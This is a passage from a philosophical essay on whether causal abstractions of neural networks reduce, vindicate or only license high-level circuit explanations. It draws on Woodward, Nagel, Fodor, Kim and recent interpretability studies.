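Philosophers disagree about what a bridge law asserts. Schaffner took bridge laws to state identities that scientists discover, for example that temperature is mean kinetic energy. *The Material Mind* points out that the equation linking temperature to mean kinetic energy relates only their numerical values and leaves open how the properties themselves are related.

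Researchers often begin by stipulating the map for a network. In the standard procedure that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe, a researcher decides which units correspond to B1, runs the network and the circuit on the same input, and takes the resulting state of those units to represent B1's value in the circuit. The units' state on any input with a matching left pair therefore counts as B1 = 1. As long as no state is assigned two different values of B1, the equation B1 = XNOR(A1, A2) holds by construction on ordinary inputs, whereas proving it for the hand-built network took three steps.

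This problem is less serious for the reductionist than it sounds, because the network's behavior can still rule out a stipulated map. If someone decides that h1 alone stands for B1, the inputs x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 = 0, x2 = 1 both make h1 equal to 0, but the pair matches only in the first case. The map would therefore have to assign two values of B1 to the same value of h1. Even when a map is consistent, the equation for C must still hold under swaps, and stipulating the map doesn't guarantee that. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues accordingly hold that such a map yields an abstraction only if it respects the network's causal laws.

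It is more worrying that researchers often learn the map. Distributed alignment search adjusts a rotation until the circuit's predictions come true as often as possible. One would be suspicious of a physicist who kept adjusting the definition of temperature until the gas law came out right. The reductionist can fairly reply that how someone finds a premise doesn't affect whether it is true, and that researchers test the rotation on swaps that the search never used. But this reply makes the map an empirical hypothesis about one network. A high IIA on a sample of swaps is then evidence that a deduction like the six steps above exists, at least on that domain, but researchers don't have the deduction itself.

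The evidence also works differently than in physics. Nobody doubts the network's arithmetic, so a successful swap can support only the map and the circuit. A failed swap does not by itself show which of the two is wrong.

### Whether the derivation explains anything

This question hardly arises on Nagel's view, because he took scientific explanation to be deduction from laws. Neural networks are a difficult case for that view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call them an example of "the pitfalls of reductionism". Researchers know every weight, yet they do not understand the system. All of the network's behavior follows from what they know, so someone can have premises that entail a result without having an explanation of it.

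The reductionist can say that these researchers lack the map, and that once they have it, the full deduction explains, for example, why the answer never depends on which object in a pair is larger. The units h1 and h2 feed the next layer with equal weights, so only their sum matters, and the sum is the same either way.

It is harder to credit this understanding to deduction itself. For a larger hand-built network with three kinds of object, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that verifies the abstraction across the whole domain, including 531,441 swaps with two sources. Such an exhaustive check proves the circuit's equations as conclusively as an algebraic argument does, but it does not show why they hold.

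Derivability also doesn't determine which of two descriptions is higher-level. A rotated network and the original can each be derived from the other, because the rotation is invertible, and every network can be derived from itself. Critics have raised the same objection to Nagel's model in general. The circuit seems to be higher-level because the map discards information, so the weights can't be recovered from the circuit, but this loss of information is a further condition that derivability does not include.

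Perhaps a reduction is valuable because it makes two theories more coherent with each other, which *Nagelian Reduction and Coherence* (van Basshuysen, 2014) discusses as one suggested aim of reduction. This fits gases better than networks, because thermodynamics had its own laws and evidence before anyone connected it to molecules. Psychologists had proposed the pair-comparing algorithm for people and animals, but before the experiments it was only one of several hypotheses about the trained network, so there was no established theory of that network to bring into line with the weights.

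### Bridge laws as a theory of their own

Nagel left open which theory a bridge law belongs to. In the preprint *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, Sticker (2026) assigns it to a third theory, a "bridge theory", whose central part is a many-to-one map from detailed states to coarse descriptions. He calls the set of detailed states that fit a description its contingent space. With two dice, the contingent space of "the sum is seven" has six members, and that of "the sum is two" has one.

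A complete bridge theory must meet three conditions, in this order:

- Partition: decide which detailed states count as the same.
- Magnitude: determine the size and shape of each contingent space.
- Closure: select some of its members, or give them weights.

Sticker's main reason for a third theory is that the last condition can require something that the lower-level theory cannot supply. To derive the one-way behavior of heat, Boltzmann assumed that the velocities of molecules are statistically independent before they collide. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so they give no reason to assume independence before collisions rather than after them.

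An abstraction map fits the first condition well, because neither the network's equations nor the circuit's determine that (1, 0) and (0, 1) should count as the same state. Sticker also requires a partition to be stable under the lower-level dynamics, which is close to requiring that an abstraction give the right result under every intervention it covers. Merging (1, 0) with (0, 0) meets neither requirement.

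Magnitude has no obvious counterpart. The laws of mechanics single out a natural way to measure volumes of states, but the equations of a ReLU network do not. An exact abstraction doesn't need such a measure. The answer is the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it doesn't matter how many such states there are or how likely each one is.

Closure fits in part. Premise D excludes the state (1, 1), for which the map gives the wrong answer, and that is a selection in Sticker's sense. The selection is fairly harmless, because anyone can work out from the network's weights which states the inputs produce. It also passes what he calls the Mirror Test, which checks whether a selection respects the symmetries of the lower-level theory. Exchanging x1 with x2 and h1 with h2 leaves both the network's equations and the set of permitted states unchanged. Sampling weights enter when researchers score an imperfect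 abstraction, since IIA depends on how often they sample each swap, which neither the network nor the circuit determines.

Sticker is therefore right, at least for networks, that the map belongs to neither of the two models it connects. This does little to weaken the reductionist's position, because once someone has proposed a map and a domain, the network's equations alone determine whether the circuit is an exact abstraction, without a further assumption like Boltzmann's. The choice of map is still open, and Sticker allows several incompatible partitions when the lower-level theory gives no reason to prefer one. A reductionist who accepts this can derive a circuit from the network, but cannot claim that the network alone determines which circuit to derive.

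## The view that an abstraction vindicates the high-level explanation

Someone who thinks that an abstraction vindicates the circuit can accept the six-step deduction. But on this view, it is correct to cite B1 and B2 and leave out the activations they summarize if B1 and B2 make a difference to the answer and someone who already knows their values would learn nothing more about the answer from the activations.

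Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, defends a view of this kind for high-level explanations in general. The view is based on the notions of proportionality, stability and conditional irrelevance.

### Proportionality and stability

In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red targets, whatever their shade, pecks at a scarlet one. The scarlet color caused the pecking, at least in the sense that the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target. But "the target was scarlet" leaves out that the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target, whereas "the target was red" covers both shades. A causal claim is proportional to the extent that it captures the conditions under which the outcome varies. If several true claims about one outcome use different variables, Woodward prefers, other things being equal, the claim that shows more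 fully what the outcome depends on.

This wording replaces an earlier one to which Franklin-Hall found a counterexample. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, fully satisfied the earlier wording because the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan. The variable does worse under the new wording because it leaves out every other color.

The left-hand units of the hand-built network allow the same comparisons. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the pair (h1, h2) is (1, 0), the right pair matches, and the answer is "no".

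| Variable | Possible values | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like "scarlet" | (1, 0), or anything else | (0, 1) would also give "no" |
| Like "scarlet or cyan" | (1, 0) or (0, 0) | What happens at (0, 1) |
| B1 | Match or no match | Nothing that affects the answer |
| The pair (h1, h2), with the answer for each state | (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Nothing that affects the answer |

B1 and the full pair satisfy proportionality equally well. Woodward accepts the same result for the pigeon, where a variable that distinguishes every shade does as well as "red", as long as one also lists which shades lead to pecking. So proportionality permits coarse variables but doesn't require them. It favors B1 over a plain record of the activations in one run, because that record doesn't show that (0, 1) would have led to the same answer.

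Stability is the extent to which a causal relationship would still hold if the background conditions changed. Changing B1 flips the circuit's answer whatever the value of B2. Raising h1 from 0 to 1 flips the network's answer when h2 is 0 but not when h2 is 1 (which no input can bring about), so the claim about h1 is less stable. The claim about B1 still holds after small changes to the last two weights, but not after a switch from 0s and 1s to arbitrary numbers.

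Franklin-Hall also objects that proportionality can favor explanations that are far too general. Suppose tickling the pigeon's chin or stimulating its cerebellum also makes it peck. A single variable for "a red target, or tickling, or stimulation" covers more of the conditions for pecking than "red" does, but citing it tells us very little about what happened, a problem she calls "explanatory hypoxia".

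The circuit has a similar problem. Let D be 1 if exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise. One can compute D from the four first-layer units, and the answer is "no" exactly when D is 1. A model that computes D from the inputs and then the answer from D is also an exact abstraction of the network, but it explains almost nothing.

Woodward replies that one should not merge variables that an experimenter can set independently. Tickling and target color are distinct in this sense, since a blindfold would block the effect of color on pecking but not the effect of tickling. B1 and B2 are distinct too, and merging them loses information. Suppose that D is 1 and an experimenter holds the left pair's result at "match". The answer becomes "yes" if only the right pair had matched, but stays "no" if the left pair already matched. The model with D can't distinguish these cases, so the circuit does better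 on proportionality.

### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward considers conditional irrelevance central to autonomy. Low-level variables are irrelevant to an outcome, conditional on some high-level variables, if three things are true:

- Some interventions on the high-level variables change the outcome.
- Some interventions on the low-level variables change the outcome.
- Once interventions have fixed the high-level variables, no further change to the low-level variables that is consistent with those values changes the outcome.

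Irrelevance is a stronger condition than multiple realization, which requires only that different low-level states realize the same high-level state. If a map merged (1, 0) with (0, 0), two states would realize one value, but the difference between them would still affect the output. Irrelevance also depends on which outcome is being explained. If the network had a second output that reported whether the first object was larger than the second, the difference between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would affect that output.

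Every exact abstraction satisfies the third condition for the interventions it covers. Let i and j be two interventions on the network that translate into the same intervention on the circuit, so that ω(i) = ω(j). Then

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) = Run(H_ω(j)) = τ(Run(L_j)).

The first and last equalities follow from the definition of exact transformation, applied to i and to j. The middle equality holds because both sides run the circuit under the same intervention. The two runs of the network therefore agree on every high-level variable, including the answer. In a constructive abstraction, if two states of a group of units have the same high-level value, setting the group to either state counts as the same high-level intervention. So setting (h1, h2) to (1, 0) must give the same answer as setting it to (0, 1).

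The proof does not establish the first condition. A high-level variable could summarize a unit that nothing else depends on, and the abstraction would still be exact. One has to check separately that the variable makes a difference. This is easy for B1, because changing it always flips the answer.

The proof also doesn't cover units that the abstraction drops. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, forcing k1 to 0 changes the answer from "no" to "yes", although B1 and B2 keep their values. The circuit variables make the details of the first layer irrelevant, but they act through the second layer, so its details still matter. Someone who says the abstraction vindicates the circuit has to treat a working second layer as a background condition, and therefore as a matter of stability.

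### The abstract invariance condition

The proof shows that abstraction implies irrelevance. Xia and Bareinboim (2024) give a result in the other direction in *Neural Causal Abstractions*. Their abstract invariance condition requires that if two low-level states translate into the same high-level state, the low-level functions must map them to results that also translate into the same high-level values. This must hold for every group of variables and every setting of the random factors outside the model. The condition is more demanding than Woodward's, which concerns only the outcome that someone wants to explain.

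Xia and Bareinboim use a simplified model of diet and heart disease, in which two forms of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, are each either high (1) or low (0). The probability of disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 in the other three cases. Suppose LDL and HDL are added together to give total cholesterol. A total of 1 can mean high LDL alone, with a risk of 0.9, or high HDL alone, with a risk of 0.1, and no high-level model can assign both probabilities to the same total. The difference LDL − HDL avoids this problem because the only two states it merges, both low and both high, carry the same risk. They add that real studies of total cholesterol often conflict, which they take as a sign of an invalid abstraction.

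They prove that a high-level model can match the low-level one on all observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities if and only if the low-level model, or another with the same probabilities, satisfies the condition. They also give a procedure for building the high-level model. To compute a high-level variable, one picks any low-level state that fits the given high-level values, applies the low-level functions and translates the result into a high-level value. The condition guarantees that every such state gives the same high-level value.

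A high-level model can use a suitable map and still be wrong. In another of their examples, patients can take two doses of a drug, but the drug helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. About 85 percent of the patients who take both recover. A high-level model with the variables "took both doses" and "recovered" can match all the observed frequencies but wrongly predict that 85 percent would recover if doctors gave everyone both doses. The true figure is 50 percent, which a different model with the same variables and map predicts correctly. Vindicating a high-level model therefore requires evidence from interventions.

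### Better or only no worse

Franklin-Hall argues that by interventionist standards, high-level explanations are always worse than detailed ones, because they represent fewer of the features the outcome depends on and so answer fewer questions about what would have happened. Woodward makes two replies.

An explanation has to show what a phenomenon depends on, and it isn't enough that someone could derive this in principle. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. Physicists got an explanation when Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer showed what superconductivity depends on.

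This reply is weaker for neural networks than for metals or stock markets, because the complete low-level model is available and anyone can run it under any intervention. For the hand-built network, one could print every result. For a language model, however, each run gives the result for only one case, and a list of separate results doesn't show a pattern.

The second reply applies to both kinds of case. If the low-level details are conditionally irrelevant, the outcome doesn't depend on them in any further way, so omitting them leaves no question about the outcome unanswered. But this shows only that the high-level explanation is no worse than the low-level one, which is all Woodward claims. He sees little reason to trust intuitions about whether the high-level explanation would still be better if we had the complete low-level one.

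Woodward discusses Christian List and Peter Menzies's stronger proposal that a high-level cause excludes its low-level realization as a cause when it is insensitive to that realization. Woodward rejects this exclusion, and it is hard to defend for networks because overwriting h1 and h2 can change the answer. The claim that B1 explains the answer better than activations do is most secure when B1 is compared with the few activations people actually cite, rather than with a full table of what each state would have led to.

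### Whether the autonomy is borrowed

A reductionist can object that all of this follows from the weights. The network's equations entail that (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect, so the circuit's autonomy seems to derive from the network.

The usual reply distinguishes independence of fact from independence of explanation. The circuit lacks independence of fact, because B1's effects could not differ while the network and the map stayed the same. Defenders of vindication don't need to claim otherwise. The circuit has independence of explanation if, once we know B1, B2 and the equation for C, further information about the units they summarize doesn't improve our account of the answer.

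Woodward concedes that a complete physics would leave out no information about what would happen to a gas. But "it all follows from physics" would be true whether that physics entailed that the microscopic details matter or that they don't. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff point out that if such details always mattered, modeling a bulldozer would require modeling its quarks. *Autonomy generalised* extends Woodward's account to allow partial autonomy, in which some low-level details stop mattering once the high-level facts are held fixed and others do not. Woodward expects partial autonomy in psychology, where neurobiological variables probably matter even when the psychological ones are fixed.

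The reply succeeds for the question of why the network output "no", but not for the questions of why C equals XNOR(B1, B2) in this network or why the circuit fails on the input 1, 0, 0.001, 0. Those two questions are about the circuit itself and can be answered only from the weights.

### A variable, an algorithm and a vocabulary

Passing a test may vindicate only part of the circuit. The near-perfect score for the model that stores only the left pair's relation is evidence that B1 is a difference-maker, but it does not show how the network does the rest of the task.

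To vindicate the algorithm, researchers also have to intervene on several variables at once. A network could keep spare copies of B1 and B2 and reverse its answer whenever both differ from their copies. Swapping B1 or B2 alone would always give the predicted answer, but swapping both could give the wrong one.

When the objects are 0s and 1s, "the left pair matches" and "the left pair contains an even number of 1s" are true of exactly the same inputs, so no test on those inputs can favor one name for B1 over the other. A test that includes a third kind of object, coded as 2, can distinguish them. The pair 2, 0 contains an even number of 1s (zero), but the network sets (h1, h2) to (2, 0) and treats the pair as a mismatch.

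Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. B2 meets all three in the circuit, because setting it to the wrong value makes the circuit give the wrong answer. But they would say that a child who compared faces correctly and then failed with arrows represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain. Words such as "same", and even more so "belief" or "goal", suggest a wider range than one abstraction test covers.

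### Explanations inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stronger, realist position, the Explanatory View, which holds that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They contrast this with treating a network as an oracle that people trust only because of outside evidence such as its track record. They start from the premise that a network that generalizes well to new inputs must have learned regularities from its training data and formed internal structure in doing so. They call the idealized explanation of the network's behavior in terms of this structure its ur-explanation, and argue that it is unique. The ur-explanation need not be interesting, since some networks memorize answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

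The Explanatory View gives researchers the target of explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely the intermediate activations an explanation gives match the network's own at each layer. Behavioral faithfulness requires only that the outputs match. The program that counts 1s is behaviorally faithful to the hand-built network, but nobody could recover its count from the network's first layer, where the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 produce the same activations.

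Taken literally, this definition favors the network over any summary of it, because the circuit has the same value for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it cannot specify the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes, including the precision needed. This is compatible with a unique ur-explanation only if the uniqueness applies to what happens in the network, not to people's summaries of it.

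The circuit counts as an extracted explanation only if a map matches it to the activations. The map must satisfy the equation for exact abstraction and also locate each step where the network has already carried it out. The BERT model that stored two words separately fails the second requirement. Word pairs with the same relation had interchangeable effects, so the relation was a difference-maker in Woodward's sense, but the network had not yet computed it at that layer. A realist would have to reject an explanation that put the relation there, even though the interchange interventions succeeded.

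The map should also work on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect this only if the algorithm uses what they call vehicles "native to how the system works". If the map picks out other states, there is little reason to expect arrows to produce the right value of B2. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helped predict how well language models would do on altered versions of a task. In a task about whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, one change is to give the price in Turkish lira. Results like this support the realist more than a high score on familiar inputs does, because the researchers did not fit the map to the new cases.

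## The view that an abstraction only licenses the high-level explanation

A researcher can use the circuit to predict and control a network without believing that the network contains an explanation. On the license view, a verified map permits this use only within the range of inputs and interventions that the tests covered. For the hand-built network, that range includes setting (h1, h2) to (1, 0) on inputs made of 0s and 1s, but excludes the input (1, 0, 0.001, 0) and forcing k1 to 0.

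Similar attitudes are common in interpretability research. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the expectation that a network has one correct set of features. Because of that expectation, researchers often treat it as a defect that sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features depending on the settings chosen. The paper proposes judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given research context. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely and turned to work that it can check on current models, using proxy tasks tied to concrete safety goals. That was a decision about research priorities, and someone who thinks that abstractions vindicate explanations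 could have made it too.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining with it

Geiger, Harding and Icard distinguish whether a network implements an algorithm from whether saying so is a good explanation.

They accept any translation as sufficient for implementation, however complicated the alignment map, because any such map gives control, at least in principle. For every intervention on the circuit, the map picks out an operation on the network that has the predicted result. These operations are modular, so one can change B1 and leave B2 alone. An interventionist who cares only about manipulation and what-if questions needs nothing more.

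This makes claims of implementation easy to satisfy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, under mild conditions, if there is no limit on the maps, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Even the circuit that stores D1 and D2, and has no variable for the right pair, implements the pair-comparing algorithm. Many people would deny that it does, and Geiger, Harding and Icard think these people are bothered by how little the claim explains.

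The authors ask more of an explanation because researchers usually want to know what the network will do on other inputs and how further training will change it. The task may also have no exact boundary. For example, nobody could list every case of summarizing a text or detecting toxic language. A good explanation of such an ability is compact and leads to accurate predictions in new circumstances.

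The child who compares shapes and faces should be able to compare arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. She only has to treat the two directions as values of A3 and A4, and B2 will then indicate whether the arrows point the same way, just as it indicated whether the faces had the same expression. If she fails, Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the original test did not probe the ability it was supposed to.

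The child's failure with arrows would not show that the algorithm was a bad summary of what she did with faces. The algorithm would still license predictions about faces, but it would license predictions about arrows only if her own processing turned a pair of arrows into the right value of B2. An experimenter could build a map that lists which of her brain states count as B2 = 1 for each pair of faces, but the list would be useless for any new state that arrows produce.

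There is some reason to expect simple algorithms to carry over to new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that people and neural networks tend to learn in ways that favor short descriptions, and researchers also favor short algorithms when they propose hypotheses. But this is only a tendency, and a search such as DAS can overfit by finding a variable that exists only on the inputs used in the search.

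### Predicting errors on altered tasks

The main evidence that located variables help to predict errors on altered inputs comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. (Icard is also an author of this study.)

Huang and colleagues mainly used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it five tasks. In the price task, the high-level model checks whether an item's price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, and answers "yes" if both are true. They altered each task in two ways that left the correct procedure unchanged but made Llama less accurate. A new currency lowered its accuracy on the price task from 96 to 91 percent, and typos lowered it to 80 percent.

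Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, reuses interchange interventions. The altered input is the source, and the bases are familiar inputs that the researchers have already checked. They copy the located variable's value from the source into each base run and see whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts. Most swaps should work if the network has processed the odd currency normally. If many fail, the network probably isn't using its usual procedure, and its answer is more likely to be wrong.

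Huang and colleagues compared this with two common methods. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own output as a measure of confidence. The other trains a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt, which researchers usually choose without causal evidence. They also trained probes on the located variables. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows one alteration per task and the best reported version of each method.

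| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe at last token | Probe on located variable | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price between bounds, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Identifying an indirect object, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | above 0.99 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, added distractor | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
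| Following an instruction, new wording | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered tasks, and its average score was 13.84 percent better than that of earlier methods. The price task shows why tests on familiar inputs can mislead. The probe at the last token scored 0.96 with ordinary prices, ahead of counterfactual simulation at 0.91, but with the new currency the probe fell to 0.63 and simulation only to 0.86.

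The advantage is smaller where researchers know less about the mechanism. The exam covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the high-level model captures little more than their shared multiple-choice format. On the reworded instruction, the simulation score beats the confidence score by less than its own standard deviation. The method can also require knowing how to extract an answer from a free-form reply. A version that skipped this step and compared only the first few tokens scored 0.62 on the new currency, no better than the confidence score.

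"Prediction" also has a narrow meaning here. The method predicts whether an answer is correct, but only after the model has processed the altered input. It can't forecast what the model would do on inputs that nobody has run. It can indicate, one input at a time, whether the abstraction still licenses the explanation, which helps someone who has to decide which answers to trust. The study does not test what happens after further training.

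A location with high IIA doesn't necessarily predict errors well. On familiar inputs, locations with higher IIA generally predicted errors better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early-layer representations had strong causal effects but predicted errors on altered inputs poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these easily whether or not it answers correctly. A researcher may use such a location to steer the model, but needs separate evidence before using it to predict errors. When two locations have similar IIAs, Huang and colleagues would prefer the one that predicts errors better.

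### Explanations and their users

If the value of an explanation depends on what people want to do with it, a theory of explanation has to mention those people. Angela Potochnik argues that an explanation must both depict what is responsible for the thing explained and be able to create understanding in its audience. In her view, most philosophers ignore the audience or give it a minor role. She adds in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* that knowing how all the causal facts bear on an event does not settle which explanation of it is adequate. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) goes further, deriving several hallmarks of explanation from the dynamics of conversation and the assumption that "why" and "because" communicate relations of dependence.

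*Dissecting explanatory power* (Ylikoski and Kuorikoski 2010) lists five respects in which one explanation can be better than another: robustness to changes in background conditions, ease of understanding, precision, accuracy, and connection with other knowledge. These often conflict. The weights of the hand-built network give a more precise explanation than the circuit does, but the circuit is much easier to reason with. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski treat understanding as an ability to draw inferences, and they judge an explanation by which what-if questions it answers and how important those questions are. By this measure, whether the weights or the circuit give the better explanation depends on what someone wants to know.

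Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that many incompatible explanations of a small network can pass the same tests. One response they offer is to be pragmatic and accept this, as long as each explanation serves goals such as prediction, control or decision-making. Someone who thinks the network runs one particular algorithm still has to choose between the explanations. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria for people who think understanding requires a single explanation.

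### Whether successful prediction calls for realism

A realist will ask why a circuit should work on inputs that weren't used to find the map. If B2 were only a bookkeeping device fitted to the old tests, its success with a new currency or with arrows would be luck. Huang and colleagues give an answer that sounds realist, which is that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behavior.

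That claim has a counterexample. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening parentheses, and the other also requires the parentheses to nest properly. The rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", which the training data did not include. All the networks were at least 99 percent accurate on strings like those in the training data, but they differed in how they classified strings such as ")(".

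Li and colleagues then examined attention, which determines how much a network draws on each position in a string. In some networks, an attention head (one of the components that compute attention) picked out the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones. Networks whose heads did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. Yet disabling the heads showed that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule, so their presence predicted rule-following without helping to produce it. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that they want a model that predicts behavior, whether or not it describes the true mechanism.

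So success on new inputs does not by itself show that an explanation is true. But the realist can ask why the pattern and the rule go together. Perhaps the same features of training produce both, just as low air pressure produces both a falling barometer and a storm. That common cause would be a real structure too, though not the one that a naive reading of the attention pattern suggests. The example also doesn't show that a map can pass intervention tests on new inputs without picking out anything the network uses, because someone who strengthened the misleading heads to strengthen the nesting rule would weaken it instead. An abstraction that licenses both prediction and control is much harder to explain away as a correlation.

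The same experiments also give reasons to keep the license narrow. The effect of disabling a head on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones. Some one-layer networks judged the new strings by their first symbol alone, a rule that would have failed on half of the invalid strings in the familiar data. Their accuracy on familiar strings did not reveal this. Before extending the license to new inputs, one can therefore reasonably want evidence that the network uses the variable on them. A realist would take that evidence as support for realism, but a pragmatist can also use it to extend the license one kind of input at a time, without making any general claim about the network's true algorithm.

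### Whether any useful fiction would do

If usefulness is the standard, a false explanation might meet it. The program that counts 1s predicts every answer the hand-built network gives on its sixteen inputs. Someone who only wants those answers has no practical reason to prefer the circuit, even though the network doesn't count anything.

Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, offers a way to limit such fictions by distinguishing two dimensions of explanatory power. The factive dimension is how much true explanatory information an explanation contains, which he takes to be information about how the outcome depends on other things. The pragmatic dimension is how readily people can use that information. Idealizations and fictions can help only pragmatically, by making true information easier to extract. Scientists may therefore use a false model if it helps them answer what-if questions correctly,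 but the model's false parts do not themselves explain the outcome. Potochnik's requirement that an explanation depict what is responsible also rules out explanations that are merely convenient, and Ylikoski and Kuorikoski include accuracy on their list.

By this standard, the counting program contains true information about how the answer depends on the inputs, but none about the effects of intervening on B2. The circuit contains both, so it is the better explanation for anyone who wants to control the network by intervening on its internal components.

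A pragmatist who gives this reply concedes that a passed test establishes truths about what the network's answers depend on, at least within the tested range. That position is close to Woodward's version of vindication, though the pragmatist and Woodward could still disagree about whether one of several successful algorithms is the network's own. A more thorough pragmatist, such as Bas van Fraassen, can refuse to concede this, because he does not tie good explanation to truth in this way. But he then has to accept that, for someone who only wants to know the sixteen answers, the counting program is as good an explanation as the circuit.

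## Whether many realizations of one variable block a reduction

In the hand-built network, the activation states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both count as B1 = 0. Philosophers call it multiple realization when many low-level states or systems produce one high-level state. The six-step deduction dealt with it by listing both states. But many philosophers have thought that multiple realization prevents the reduction of psychology to neuroscience, or economics to physics, because no usable list of the low-level states exists.

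### Octopuses and money

The argument goes back to Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States*, first published in 1967. Putnam argued against the claim that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. Anyone who makes this claim has to find a state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. They have to do the same for every other psychological state. If hunger has one physical correlate in octopuses and another in mammals, the theory fails.

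Putnam thought a common physical state was possible, because octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But he thought it more likely that pain is a functional state, specified by how it depends on inputs and other states and by what it leads to. The circuit specifies B1 in this way and leaves open what B1 is made of.

Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to every science other than physics. His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People pay with wampum, dollar bills or checks, so a physical description of all monetary exchanges would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated conditions joined by "or". A bridge law would also have to cover every possible form of payment, including those nobody has used.

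Fodor accepts that each monetary exchange is a physical event. He denies that the list of physical descriptions covering these exchanges picks out a natural kind, which for him is roughly a category that appears in the laws of a science. If he is right, the statement linking money to physics is not a law, and the reduction fails by the standard he is attacking.

Fodor doesn't think that separate physical laws for each item on the list add up to one law covering them all. He thinks it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. He admits that nobody has to agree, but anyone who disagrees needs a different account of natural kinds.

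### Jade, emeralds and boiling water

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, writes out the derivation that Fodor rejects. Suppose the high-level law is "if P then Q", P has the realizers R1 to Rn, and Q has the realizers S1 to Sn:

1. If Ri then Si, for each i from 1 to n.
2. So if R1 or … or Rn, then S1 or … or Sn.
3. P holds if and only if R1 or … or Rn does.
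4. Q holds if and only if S1 or … or Sn does.
5. So if P then Q.

Sober does not see why the disjunctions in the derivation should stop it from explaining the law. The law that water boils above 100°C also covers many cases, such as 101°C and 102°C. Someone might answer that water boils by the same process at each of these temperatures, whereas the realizers of P may bring about Q in different ways. Sober accepts this contrast but does not see why it should keep disjunctions out of laws.

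Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses Fodor's argument against psychology itself. He asks why pain should be a kind if its realizers are too mixed to form one. He compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the green samples ever examined had been jadeite, "Jade is green" would look well confirmed, but nobody would have any evidence about nephrite. Similarly, if human and Martian brains work differently, experiments on human pain give little reason to expect the same results in Martians. Kim concludes that psychology would break up into separate theories for different physical structures.

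Kim does not object to disjunctions as such. Every emerald is either African or non-African, but "emeralds are green" is still a good law because the two groups are alike in the ways that matter. Whether multiple realization blocks a reduction in a network therefore depends on whether the realizers are alike in the relevant ways, as emeralds are, or different, as the two minerals called jade are.

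### Many states in one network

An abstraction map specifies the disjunction that Fodor thought unusable. In the hand-built network, it maps (h1, h2) to B1 = 0 if the pair is (1, 0) or (0, 1). These two states are like the emeralds, because they have the same effect on the answer. Kim holds that scientific kinds group things by their causal powers, so by his standard the two states belong together, at least for explaining the answer. Any exact abstraction guarantees that the states it merges have the same effect on the answer, which is the conditional irrelevance that Woodward requires.

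The jade problem can still arise in testing. Suppose the second layer ignored h2, so that (0, 1) had the same effect as (0, 0). If a researcher tested B1 only on inputs whose first object was at least as large as the second, h2 would always be 0 and every swap would succeed. The tests would confirm the map for (1, 0) and give no evidence about (0, 1).

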